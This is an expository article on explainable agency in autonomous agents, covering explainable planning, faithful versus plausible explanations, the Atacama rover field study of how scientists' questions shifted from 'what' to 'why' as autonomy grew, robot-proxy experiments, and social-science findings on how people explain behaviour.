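# Explaining the behaviour of autonomous agents: the research, its roots in social science, and why it became a priority

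## What it means for an agent to explain its behaviour

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous system, such as a robot, an automated car or a character in a computer game, to account for its decisions and actions in terms that people understand. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a two-page call for research that starts from three situations. A self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, and its passenger wants to know why. In a computer game, a computer-controlled ally blocks the player's path, and the player wants to know what the move is for. A military robot abandons a high-priority goal for another, and its commander asks for a justification.

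These people want different things. The passenger is probably missing one fact, such as a closed road, and a few words would supply it. The player needs to work out what the ally will do next. The commander set the priorities herself, so she wants to know whether the robot had good reason to depart from them, and to judge that she needs to know what else it could have done. "Because it got me closer to the goal" would help none of them. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, give that reply as an example of stating the obvious. They say that a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that she believes the system has and she lacks. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, similarly treat explanation as an interaction, in which whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener needs, already knows and is trying to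 do.

### Agents and degrees of autonomy

An agent, in this literature, is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions over time in some environment, such as a road, a seabed or a game map. Its level of autonomy is how far it senses, plans and acts without outside guidance. Older scales ran along a single line from full human control to full machine control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead proposed considering whether and how far to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A shorter version for robots combines analysis and decision into planning, which leaves three types of autonomy (sensing, planning and acting), each of which can be low, moderate or high.

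A car that keeps its lane on a motorway while the driver picks the route has considerable autonomy in sensing and acting but very little in planning. If it takes the wrong exit, the car has no reasons to explain, because the driver made that choice. Once the car also plans the route, the reasons for the turn are in the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. In this case, the person who used to steer now watches the car and decides when to step in.

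### One output or a whole course of action

Most research on explainable AI has dealt with the narrower problem of finding which features of an input led a trained model to its output. For example, a researcher may want to know why a model labelled a photograph of a tomato "dog". Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, call this data-driven explanation. They contrast it with goal-driven explanation, also called explainable agency, in which a robot or agent accounts for its behaviour to a lay user. Goal-driven explanation can also apply to agents that use machine learning.

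The goal-driven problem is harder mostly because the reason for an action may lie hours ahead of it. Fox and colleagues describe an electricity network managed by a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Early in the afternoon, the planner reversed the current through a transformer to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure anything. An engineer who looked only at the network's afternoon state would have found no reason for the switch.

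Their main worked example has two rovers that must photograph an object, sample rock at one place and soil at another, and send back the data. The planner finds a plan that takes 53 time units, in which Rover0 samples the rock and Rover1 does everything else. A user asks why Rover0 took the rock sample. The literal answer is that Rover0 could then transmit the rock data, but the user can already see that from the plan. She probably means "why Rover0 instead of Rover1?", since people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. To answer that, Fox and colleagues took the sampling action away from Rover0 and ran the planner again. The new plan gave every task to Rover1 and took 63 time units.

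That is a better answer, but it leaves open why Rover0 now does nothing. When they required the plan to use Rover0, the planner only added a pointless drive. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without sampling that rock, the planner found no plan. In the problem as described, Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover1 has a suitable camera for the photograph, so sampling the rock was the only useful thing Rover0 could do.

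Plans also change while an agent carries them out. In the same paper, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a structure along a planned route when it observes, at time 215, that two waypoints are not connected after all. It was not due to travel between them until time 401. The monitoring software keeps a list of the facts on which the remaining steps depend, so it can immediately report which fact has changed and which later step has become impossible. Without that list, an operator would see the vehicle change its route for no apparent reason. A log of positions and motor commands would not help much, because it includes neither the abandoned plan nor the step that would have failed.

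### The definition of explainable agency

Langley and colleagues wrote their definition for agents that search for a plan, execute it and adapt it when necessary. The agent starts with a complex set of objectives that require extended activity, and with background knowledge about the categories, relations and activities relevant to them. It must produce records of the decisions it made while planning, executing and monitoring; summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms people can understand; and understandable answers to questions about particular choices. Their model case is a robot that carries out a military mission with little or no contact and is then debriefed by a human supervisor. They expect explaining such extended activity to be far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a film recommendation system might do.

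The task requires four abilities:

- The agent can explain the decisions it made while generating a plan, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for preferring one and what it expected from each.
- It can report which actions it executed, in more or less detail as the listener requires, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or say what it would have done in other circumstances.
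- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever format it uses internally.

The rover example falls short of the first of these. Langley and colleagues ask for the alternatives the agent considered, but the planner computed the all-Rover1 plan only after the user had asked about it. The comparison shows that using Rover0 was the better choice, but it isn't evidence that the planner ever weighed the two rovers against each other.

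An accurate record of how an agent made its decisions may also not be in terms that people find familiar. Many planners choose each step using a numerical estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which they compute from a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues think these terms are unsuitable for explaining things to humans. They are probably right, but then somebody has to translate the number into a reason, and the translation can be inaccurate.

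To support the four abilities, Langley and colleagues propose three components. The agent needs a representation of its domain, plans and choices that people could understand. It needs an episodic memory, which records the states, actions and values it considered, along with its reasons. This memory also records the steps it executed and the anomalies that made it revise the plan. Finally, the agent needs a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of the memory and report it. In 2017 they knew of no system that had all four abilities, although a few earlier agents for simulated combat had recorded their decisions and given reasons on request. They thought that much of the technology already existed and that the main task was to integrate it.

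*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a system in which a BDI agent (one with explicit beliefs, desires or goals, and intentions or adopted plans) makes the decisions. A separate module, the Explainer, answers the operator's questions using information about which events triggered which plans and what the agent believed at the time. To explain a past action, the Explainer only has to collect stored information. If the operator asks why the system will not do something in future, the stored information may not contain the answer, and the Explainer has to trigger the agent's reasoning again to test whether the goal is feasible.

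### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a hospital robot carrying medicines between wards takes a longer route because a technician has marked a door in the main corridor as locked on its map. A nurse asks why it went that way, and its screen reads, "The main corridor was crowded." She sees that the corridor is crowded and accepts the explanation. But the robot's route planner takes no account of crowds. The sentence came from a separate program, which had learned from examples what sort of reason people give for a detour.

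That explanation describes the corridor accurately but gives the wrong reason for the robot's behaviour. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

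They argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanation than without it is not enough either. In their example, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

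A more direct test is to remove the cause that the explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes. In the hospital, an engineer could empty the corridor in simulation and run the route planner again; the robot would still go the long way round. Researchers test text models similarly by erasing the words that an explanation marks as important. Such tests also rely on assumptions; erasure, for example, assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, which is often doubtful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

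Jacovi and Goldberg would judge faithfulness by degree. An explanation simplifies, so it always loses something, and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They would therefore ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. They also warn against assuming, without checking, that any system is transparent. Fox and colleagues reasonably argue that planners are easier to explain than neural networks because programmers know how a planner makes each choice. Engineers can use that knowledge to check a planner's explanations, but they still need to do so, because Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies to planners too.

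### Mental models and the test of prediction

The nurse now has a wrong mental model of the robot. Hoffman and colleagues describe a mental model as basically the user's understanding of the system, and she uses hers to predict how the robot will behave. People form these models with or without help. Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that users tend to credit robots with mental states, so when a robot gives no explanation, they make one up, and it may not match anything inside the machine.

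The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they liked it. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and built a questionnaire to measure it. In a small trial, eight volunteers rated explanations of familiar technologies such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse, included irrelevant details and made some incorrect statements, so we can't tell from the trial whether the raters noticed the errors or just the lack of detail. A harder test would have included explanations that were fluent and detailed but false.

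The nurse did feel satisfied, but her predictions about the robot can still be wrong. If asked which way it will go at three in the morning, when the corridor is empty, she will say the short way, and anyone watching the robot can see that she is mistaken. Langley and colleagues accordingly list ratings of clarity and trust as subjective measures, and suggest people's ability to predict the agent in future situations as a more objective one. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports a related proposal, that a good explanation should enable users to answer questions about what the system would do if things were different. Trust needs the same caution as satisfaction, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should raise trust only where that is justified.

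Marking people's predictions of a program's behaviour only as right or wrong can hide a real difference between two explanations. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 participants predict the next move of a program that played a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. A blind guess on an empty board is right once in 36 times, and someone who understands the program fairly well may still often miss the exact square, so with right-or-wrong marking nearly everybody scores close to zero. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore give partial credit according to how highly the program itself rated the chosen square. The problem is much worse in larger games, such as one version of the strategy game StarCraft, for which they cite an estimate of about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at every step.

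Even a good score can mislead, because people can learn to predict an agent just by watching it, and a false explanation can lead to correct predictions for a long time. A nurse who works only afternoons, when the corridor is always crowded, would correctly expect the long route every day. To catch the error, the test has to include a situation like the empty corridor at night, where the reason on the screen and the mark on the map lead to different routes.

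## A desert rover observed at three levels of autonomy

In 2004 and 2005, a group of scientists in Pittsburgh directed a rover in the Atacama Desert of Chile. Unlike the nurse in the hospital, they could not see the robot, and they had to work out what it had done mostly from the data it returned. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007), a field study of both seasons, found that what confused the scientists changed as the rover became more autonomous.

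### The teams and their observers

The rover, Zoë, had four wheels and ran on solar power. It carried cameras, a spectrometer and, underneath, a fluorescence imager that could detect biological molecules such as DNA. NASA provided most of the funding for the project, Life in the Atacama, which used the desert to prepare for robotic exploration of Mars. The scientists were biologists, geologists and instrument specialists looking for signs of life. They sent a team of engineers in Chile plans listing where the rover should go and what it should measure. The engineers interpreted each plan, commanded the rover and sent back the data. The scientists communicated with the rover only twice a day, once to receive data and once to send a new plan.

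*Robot-Proxy Grounding*, Stubbs's doctoral thesis (2008), describes how the researchers worked. One observer sat with the scientists in Pittsburgh while one or two others stayed with the engineers and the rover in Chile. They spent 138 hours in Pittsburgh and 241 in Chile in 2004, and 254 and 239 hours respectively in 2005. The observers at the two sites limited their contact so that each would see events as the people around her did. As a result, when the scientists were puzzled, the notes from Chile sometimes contained the answer.

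The researchers then searched the field notes, emails, presentations and rover plans for errors and miscommunications, and picked out those in which the scientists and the rover lacked shared knowledge. They counted 57 such problems in two weeks of operations in 2004 and 91 in 23 days in 2005, about four a day in both years, although the rover could do much more on its own in 2005.

### Common ground between people and a rover

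Common ground is the knowledge that partners in a joint activity share and know they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed the idea to explain conversation. Two rescue workers at a collapsed building, for instance, both know how to search it, who is inside and how many survivors they have found, and each can rely on the other knowing these things.

People build common ground in two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the speaker can't assume the information is shared. If someone says that John is going on holiday, the listener may ask, "John Green or John Smith?" The speaker then clarifies the remark, and they continue until both are satisfied.

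It helps if the speaker can see the listener. In one experiment that Stubbs describes, a director told a builder how to assemble a Lego model. When directors could see the builders' work, they changed their instructions mid-sentence in response to a nod or a pointed finger, and the builders were much faster and more accurate.

The images and measurements Zoë sent back amounted to a presentation, but the rover could not tell whether the scientists had understood them, or present the information differently if they were confused. The acceptance phase was missing, so any misunderstanding lasted until the scientists noticed it themselves.

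### From the glowing image to the missing follow-ups

In 2004 the rover had little autonomy. It could detect obstacles, but it had trouble keeping track of its position, and the engineers often had to drive it and operate its instruments by hand. One day the scientists received a fluorescence image in which nearly half the view was glowing. The glow might have come from life, a broken camera or something nobody had thought of. They spent nearly a day investigating before concluding that it was sunlight. They had lacked information about the conditions in which the rover took the picture, and Stubbs argues that they could have cleared up such problems if they had been there to watch.

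During regular operations in 2005, the rover had moderate autonomy and could drive itself between locations the scientists had chosen. The engineers had also begun to send a daily "robot report", which listed the actions the rover had carried out, those that had failed and any instrument faults. This report substituted for information the rover should have provided itself.

Even so, the scientists had trouble on three days with what they called context images. These were ordinary photographs of the area around a patch of ground that the rover had examined with the fluorescence imager. The rover ploughed a marker into the ground after each fluorescence image, but the scientists apparently didn't realise this, so they hadn't told it to drive far enough forward for the photograph. They worked out the cause from the returned data and the robot report, and adjusted their commands.

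The scientists also struggled to find out how far the rover had travelled. The planning tool, the written plan, the wheel odometer and the rover's position estimate all gave different distances, none of them correct. They settled on the figure in the robot report. Stubbs considers the report helpful but inadequate, because the scientists did all the adjusting and the rover never learned to communicate better with them.

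For parts of the 2005 season the rover also ran a "science autonomy" system, which gave it high autonomy. As it travelled, it could take a quick fluorescence image that tested only for chlorophyll, analyse the result and, if it detected signs of life, take a full set of fluorescence images. On five days the scientists knew exactly what the rover had done but discussed why it had not taken these follow-up images when they thought it should have. They examined the chlorophyll images to see how strong the signal was, calculated the time of day to see whether sunlight might have interfered, and asked an engineer how the software made its decisions.

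The engineers in Chile could partly explain the missing follow-ups, because they knew that water on the rocks or sunlight under the rover sometimes upset the follow-up mechanism. More follow-ups went missing because rounding had altered the numbers in the scientists' commands. The scientists did not know about either problem.

Watching the rover would probably not have shown why it drove on. A person standing next to it would have seen it take a chlorophyll image and leave, whether the signal was too weak, sunlight had spoiled the image or a rounded number had changed the instruction. She might have noticed the sunlight, but she would not have known that it affected the software's analysis. The robot report did not help either, because it listed the rover's actions without the reasons for them. The scientists needed the kind of record that Langley and colleagues propose, which would include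 the result the software computed from each image and the rule it applied.

Stubbs's earlier interviews with museum staff also suggest that seeing a robot is not enough to understand it. The staff worked with a small rover that visitors used to search for simulated life in an indoor "Mars yard". One employee thought the hardest thing for the rover was judging where its wheels were, because he had seen it drag them along the side of a rock. In fact, the rover could not sense where its wheels were relative to obstacles, and did not try to. Two employees at the National Air and Space Museum could not work out why their rover ran properly in the offices upstairs but not on the exhibition floor.

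### The shift from "what" to "why"

Stubbs and colleagues conclude that the obstacles to common ground change with the robot's level of autonomy. At low and moderate levels, the scientists mainly needed to know what the rover had done and in what conditions, while at the high level they mainly needed to know why it had made its decisions. Stubbs uses "transparency" to mean the understanding of a robot's logic that people develop as they work with it. As autonomy increased, the main cause of problems concerning the rover's autonomy shifted almost entirely from missing context to a lack of transparency. Transparency problems generally took more days to resolve.

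Part of this result is expected, since a rover that engineers steer by hand makes few decisions of its own to explain. The less obvious findings are that the scientists could not explain the rover's behaviour even with a daily list of accurate facts, and that "why" questions took longer to answer. These findings are the study's main contribution, but they come from one team using one rover, with no comparison group.

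Other things also changed as the rover's autonomy increased. By 2005 the project had a season's experience, and the scientists could find out much of what the rover had done from the robot report. Either change could have reduced their questions about what it had done, even if the rover had stayed the same. The 2005 season offers a partial check, because the rover worked both in regular operations and with the science autonomy system that year. Even with daily reports, the scientists were still confused about what the rover had done in regular operations, while with the science autonomy system they were confused about why it had done it. But that system was new, and its follow-up mechanism was unreliable. The scientists may have asked "why" so often because it kept failing, in which case a well-tested system with the same autonomy would have puzzled them less.

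The chart on which Stubbs bases her claim of a shift is also limited to autonomy-related problems whose most significant cause was missing context or a lack of transparency, so it can't show that other kinds of confusion went away. She reports that scientists using the science autonomy system still had trouble establishing which objects and places the data referred to, and that distance from the rover remained an obstacle.

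The two causes are also hard to separate. Sunlight produced the glowing image in 2004 and was one reason for the missing follow-ups in 2005. A scientist who asked why the rover had not followed up might have needed to hear about the weather as well as the software. A researcher could class that as missing context or a lack of transparency, depending on whether she thinks the weather or the software mattered more.

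Professional background may also have mattered. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen had already traced problems in the first season to the different disciplines of the people involved, as well as to distance (*Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2006). The scientists relied on engineers to explain the science autonomy system's algorithms. A team of roboticists might have found the same decisions easier to follow.

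The basic pattern will probably hold for other robots and teams, but how quickly the questions change and how much longer the new ones take to answer could easily differ.

### The robot proxy

The scientists' reasons often did not reach the rover or the engineers either. One engineer, following a plan in 2005, remarked, "For some reason, they want another [panorama], so that's what I'll do now." The scientists had designed a standard set of measurements along a 180-metre line, which was valid only if the rover completed all of it, but they could not mark the measurements as belonging together in their planning software. On day 17 the engineers considered skipping the first half of a line. One argued that half a line was worthless to the scientists and that they should skip all of it, but another decided to start from the middle anyway. The scientists declared the result invalid. On a real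 space mission, the rover would have no engineers beside it and would have to make such decisions itself.

Stubbs proposed a "robot proxy" to deal with both sides of the problem. This is a program that holds a model of the robot's abilities and a description of the user's goals, and stands in for the robot while the user is writing a plan. Contact with the real rover was rare and a bad plan could waste a day, but the scientists could spend another hour or two on a plan at little cost, because the rover had already stopped for the night. The proxy supplies the missing acceptance phase:

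1. The scientist enters an action, such as taking an image at a certain spot.
2. The proxy checks whether the robot can do it and whether it fits the rest of the plan.
3. If so, the proxy confirms the action. If not, it reports the problem and asks for a correction, and the scientist can request more detail.
4. The scientist corrects the action, and the proxy checks it again.

The same procedure applies to all the actions at one location and to the plan as a whole.

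In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tested a simple version of the proxy with 36 graduate students and staff who had a background in computer science. Each participant directed a simulated rover to clean and photograph three buried fragments of a stone tablet. For each fragment, they chose from five plans, only one of which would produce a complete picture. They had up to three attempts at each fragment, with a new set of plans each time. Half of the participants could ask the proxy for feedback before sending a plan, and it showed them a scale drawing of the robot, the fragment and the area that an instrument would cover.

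Participants with the proxy sent a correct plan in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for those without it. Someone who chose at random and used all three attempts would succeed about 49 per cent of the time, so people without the proxy did only a little better than guessing. The proxy group also felt more effective and had a stronger sense of collaborating with the system.

Stubbs and her co-authors also claim that the proxy gave people more accurate mental models, but the evidence for this is weaker. After the task, participants answered 14 scored questions about the robot's structure and abilities. The proxy group got 54 per cent right and the others 45 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. People can use a preview of a plan's outcome to choose a better plan without learning much about how the robot works.

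A second experiment, which Stubbs reports in her thesis, used the full proxy and a harder task. Sixteen robotics students, eight in each group, wrote their own plans for a simulated robot to photograph rocks with two instruments. The proxy group needed significantly fewer plans and captured more of each rock with the fluorescence imager. They were also significantly more accurate at predicting, before each plan ran, whether the instruments' views would overlap and how much of the rock would appear in each image.

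This resembles the test of prediction that Langley and colleagues recommend, but the proxy made it easier. Before answering, participants could call up a diagram of the ground each instrument would cover, with a warning if the views did not overlap enough. Their correct predictions may show only that they had read the screen. The quiz people took after the task in the earlier experiment was a better test of what they had learned, and the advantage there was uncertain.

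Neither experiment addressed the problem of the missing follow-ups. The simulated robots carried out the plans people gave them and made no scientific decisions. The proxy helped people foresee what a plan would do, but it did not have to explain why a robot had chosen one action over another.

### Later studies

A direct test of the Atacama finding would vary a robot's autonomy and measure what people wanted explained. Later studies have tended to do only one of these.

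*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of automated cars that do all the driving, found little earlier research on whether the degree of autonomy changes the effect of an explanation. Its own experiment varied autonomy only by letting the driver, in one of four conditions, approve or reject the car's action after hearing the explanation. The experiment measured trust, preference, anxiety and mental workload, but not what people wanted explained.

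*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) varied autonomy more widely. Participants considered four versions of the same household robot: fully autonomous, programmed by the user, operated remotely by another person, and controlled directly by the user. But participants reported how much control they felt they had, not what they wanted the robot to explain.

*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) measured whether people wanted a robot to explain itself, but did not vary its autonomy. Participants in an online experiment watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They did not know that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The experimenters varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. In all six conditions, people thought that the robot should explain itself, and they found its gestures confusing without an explanation. This supports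 Stubbs's view that watching a robot may not reveal its reasons, but it also shows that people want explanations even for a simple failure that involves no sophisticated decision.

Surprise may therefore matter as much as autonomy. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people want explanations more when a robot's behaviour surprises them. That would fit the Atacama scientists, who asked about the follow-up images because they had expected the rover to take them. To separate the two influences, an experiment would have to compare robots that differ in autonomy but whose behaviour is equally surprising.

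## How people explain behaviour and what they ask of machines

Psychologists have long known that people ask "why" mostly about events that seem abnormal or unexpected. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were neglecting this and many other findings from the social sciences about explanation, and that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He likened this to inmates running an asylum, because the experts who understand a program best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

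Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, cognitive psychology and social psychology. He concentrated on everyday explanations of why a particular event happened and drew four main conclusions. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not all of them. They fit explanations to the listener, as in any conversation. Quoting probabilities rarely satisfies someone who wants to know why something happened.

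### Fact and foil

Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". To explain why P happened rather than Q, he argues, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

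Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If an entomologist asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", it only needs to answer that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. A full explanation would have to cover the other features too. The foil, "beetle", shortens the answer and shows which part of the program's reasoning puzzles the entomologist.

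An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports the idea. They asked some participants to describe particular robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. People who gave descriptions mentioned significantly more features, while people who gave explanations picked out those that set one category apart from another.

Miller criticises AI systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, leaving the user to find the difference. In Fox and colleagues' rover example, the user needs to know only that the mission would take ten time units longer if Rover1 did everything, so she does not have to read both plans.

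People often leave the foil unstated, so the system has to infer it. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not help because, as Lipton shows, the answer would have to include all the causes of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. For instance, if a patient asks why a program classified her as at risk of glaucoma, it could tell her how she differs from typical people without the disease.

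Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and want to know the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. This seems right, since a passenger may only want to know why the car turned left instead of right, but an engineer investigating a crash may need the whole chain, including causes that nobody thought to ask about.

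### Choosing among the causes

Even a simple event has more causes than people want in an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew a diagram of the causes in the story and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash.

Kahneman and Tversky gave participants one of two versions of a story. In one, Mr Jones took an unusual route to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his normal route but left a little early. Participants imagined that they were members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read about the unusual route tended to wish that he had not taken it, while those who read about the early departure more often wished that he had left at the usual time. When people were asked to take the side of the truck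 driver's family instead, they more often changed something done by the driver, a teenager under the influence of drugs.

The kinds of cause behind the crash stayed the same, but people chose whatever was abnormal as the explanation, and their choice also depended on whose side they were on. People also prefer explanations that involve deliberate acts to those that involve accidents. In another experiment, Hilton and his colleagues described a car accident on an icy road. Participants considered the ice a better explanation when someone had deliberately sprayed water on the road than when someone had spilled it by mistake, and better after a spill than after a storm.

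An agent that explained itself this way would have to know what its listener considers normal. It would also leave out true causes that the listener may need to predict what it will do next. To test this, Kulesza and colleagues varied whether a song recommender's explanations were correct (sound) and whether they covered all the causes (complete), then examined how well users understood the program. Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best mental models, though they took more effort to use. Completeness helped more than soundness, but people trusted the program less when its explanations were complete and unsound.

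This result is in some tension with the finding that people expect only one or two causes. Someone may be content with a single cause and still understand the system less well than if she had heard all of them. Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are sound and complete but don't overwhelm the user. This is sensible, but the designer still has to decide how much detail would overwhelm them.

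### Fitting the explanation to the listener

People also decide which causes to leave out based on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both his character and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then had to explain the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants were told that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the fight, and others that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to mention an abnormal factor that they thought the partner had not heard of.

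Miller follows Hilton in treating explanation as a conversation, subject to the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. Saying no more than necessary matters because superfluous facts can change what people conclude. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict a student's grades. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also received irrelevant details about him, and their predictions were less extreme in both cases. They apparently assumed that the details were relevant because someone had mentioned them. When Tetlock and his colleagues told people that a random procedure had selected the details, the effect disappeared.

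An agent that answers every question by displaying its whole log may obscure the entry that matters. The full log is still necessary, because people can select only from what has been recorded.

### One diagnosis or three

Suppose a person draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is true, but it does not explain how this ball became red, as "because someone painted it" would. Similarly, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got the same mark. Miller concludes that a statistical regularity explains little unless the speaker also gives its cause.

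He makes a more doubtful claim about how likely an explanation is to be true. Much of the evidence comes from Read and Marcus-Newhall, who wrote a story about a woman called Cheryl. She has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. One group of participants received explanations that each covered one symptom: she has stopped exercising (weight gain), she has mononucleosis (fatigue) or she has a stomach virus (nausea). Another group read that she is pregnant, which explains all three symptoms. A third group read that she has stopped exercising and has both illnesses.

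Miller reports that participants rated how probable and how good each explanation was. They preferred pregnancy to the combination of three causes, and preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms. The ratings measure what readers of a short story found convincing, so they cannot show whether those readers would have been right about a real patient.

Tania Lombrozo pointed out that the preference might not be a bias. If each of the four conditions independently affects one woman in ten, the chance of pregnancy is 1 in 10, and the chance of the other three together is 1 in 1,000. People who prefer pregnancy are therefore choosing the more likely explanation.

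With other numbers, the simple explanation is less likely. Suppose half of women have stopped exercising, a fifth have mononucleosis, a fifth have a stomach virus and only one in a hundred is pregnant. The chance of the first three together is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, twice the chance of pregnancy. Lombrozo gave participants a similar problem about a patient. They chose the single cause when she did not tell them how common each disease was. When she did, the preference was weaker, but many still chose the single cause even if separate causes were more likely. The preference weakened further when she worked out the joint probability for them. People evidently find it hard to combine probabilities, but they do take them into account.

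Miller's claim that probabilities "probably don't matter" is therefore too strong, and he qualifies it himself by saying that truth and likelihood are important. It should not be taken literally in robotics, where several faults often occur together. The Atacama rover's missing follow-up images, for instance, had several causes. A program that preferred a single cause would have given the scientists a simpler explanation but left most of the problem unsolved.

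### Reasons and causes

People usually explain what somebody did by what she wanted and thought, rather than by the kind of causes they would give for a ball's movement or a symptom. They do this so readily that they extend it to moving shapes. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities.

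The psychologist Bertram Malle developed the account of such explanations that Miller considers the most complete. It starts from a distinction between intentional and unintentional behaviour. For an act to count as intentional, the person must want some outcome, believe that the act can bring it about and form an intention to do it. She must also be able to do it and be aware that she is doing it. Suppose a woman walks back to her house, slips on the step and then goes in. In Malle's terms, people could explain this in four ways:

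- They explain the slip by a cause, such as ice on the step, because she did not intend it.
- They explain her return by her reasons. These are her beliefs ("she thinks the key is in the house"), her desires ("she wants the key") and her valuings, or what she likes and dislikes.
- They may instead give the causal history of those reasons, such as that she is forgetful. This lies in the background and need not have entered her thoughts.
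- If the question is how she managed to get in, they mention an enabling factor, such as an unlocked door.

People often explain a group's behaviour differently depending on whether its members share a purpose. When O'Laughlin and Malle asked why everyone in a department store had come there, participants tended to give a background cause, such as a sale. When asked about a group of friends, participants more often said that the friends wanted to spend the day shopping together.

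The wording of an explanation also matters. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees with her, while "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves open whether she is right. Robot designers face the same choice. The hospital robot that took the long way round could report "the door is locked" or "my map shows the door as locked". The second version gives the nurse a reason to check the door.

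Malle's scheme fits some machines well. A BDI agent's beliefs and goals can serve as its reasons. Miller compares a planner's policy of minimising cost to a personality trait, since it stays the same across tasks. He would therefore class "because it was cheaper" as a causal history of reasons. He warns that such explanations can make an agent look irrational, because they leave out what it was trying to achieve.

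### Explanations people expect from robots

Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the same terms that they use for each other. Their 2019 study indicated that people explain the intentional actions of both robots and humans by citing beliefs, desires and causal histories of reasons. People may also refer to a robot's programming.

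Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, built on that work and tested whether a robot's appearance affects the explanations people expect from it. They recruited 180 people in Britain and showed each a picture of one of three robots. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao 46 and the very lifelike Nadine 97. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one.

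Most of the resulting 1,800 explanations implied that the robot could perceive, think or want something. The proportion was 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. Participants who saw a more human-like robot mentioned an instruction from the user less often. Those who saw the Toyota robot were more likely to refer to its sensors or say that it had scanned something. Kopecka and Such found only four explanations that mentioned feelings.

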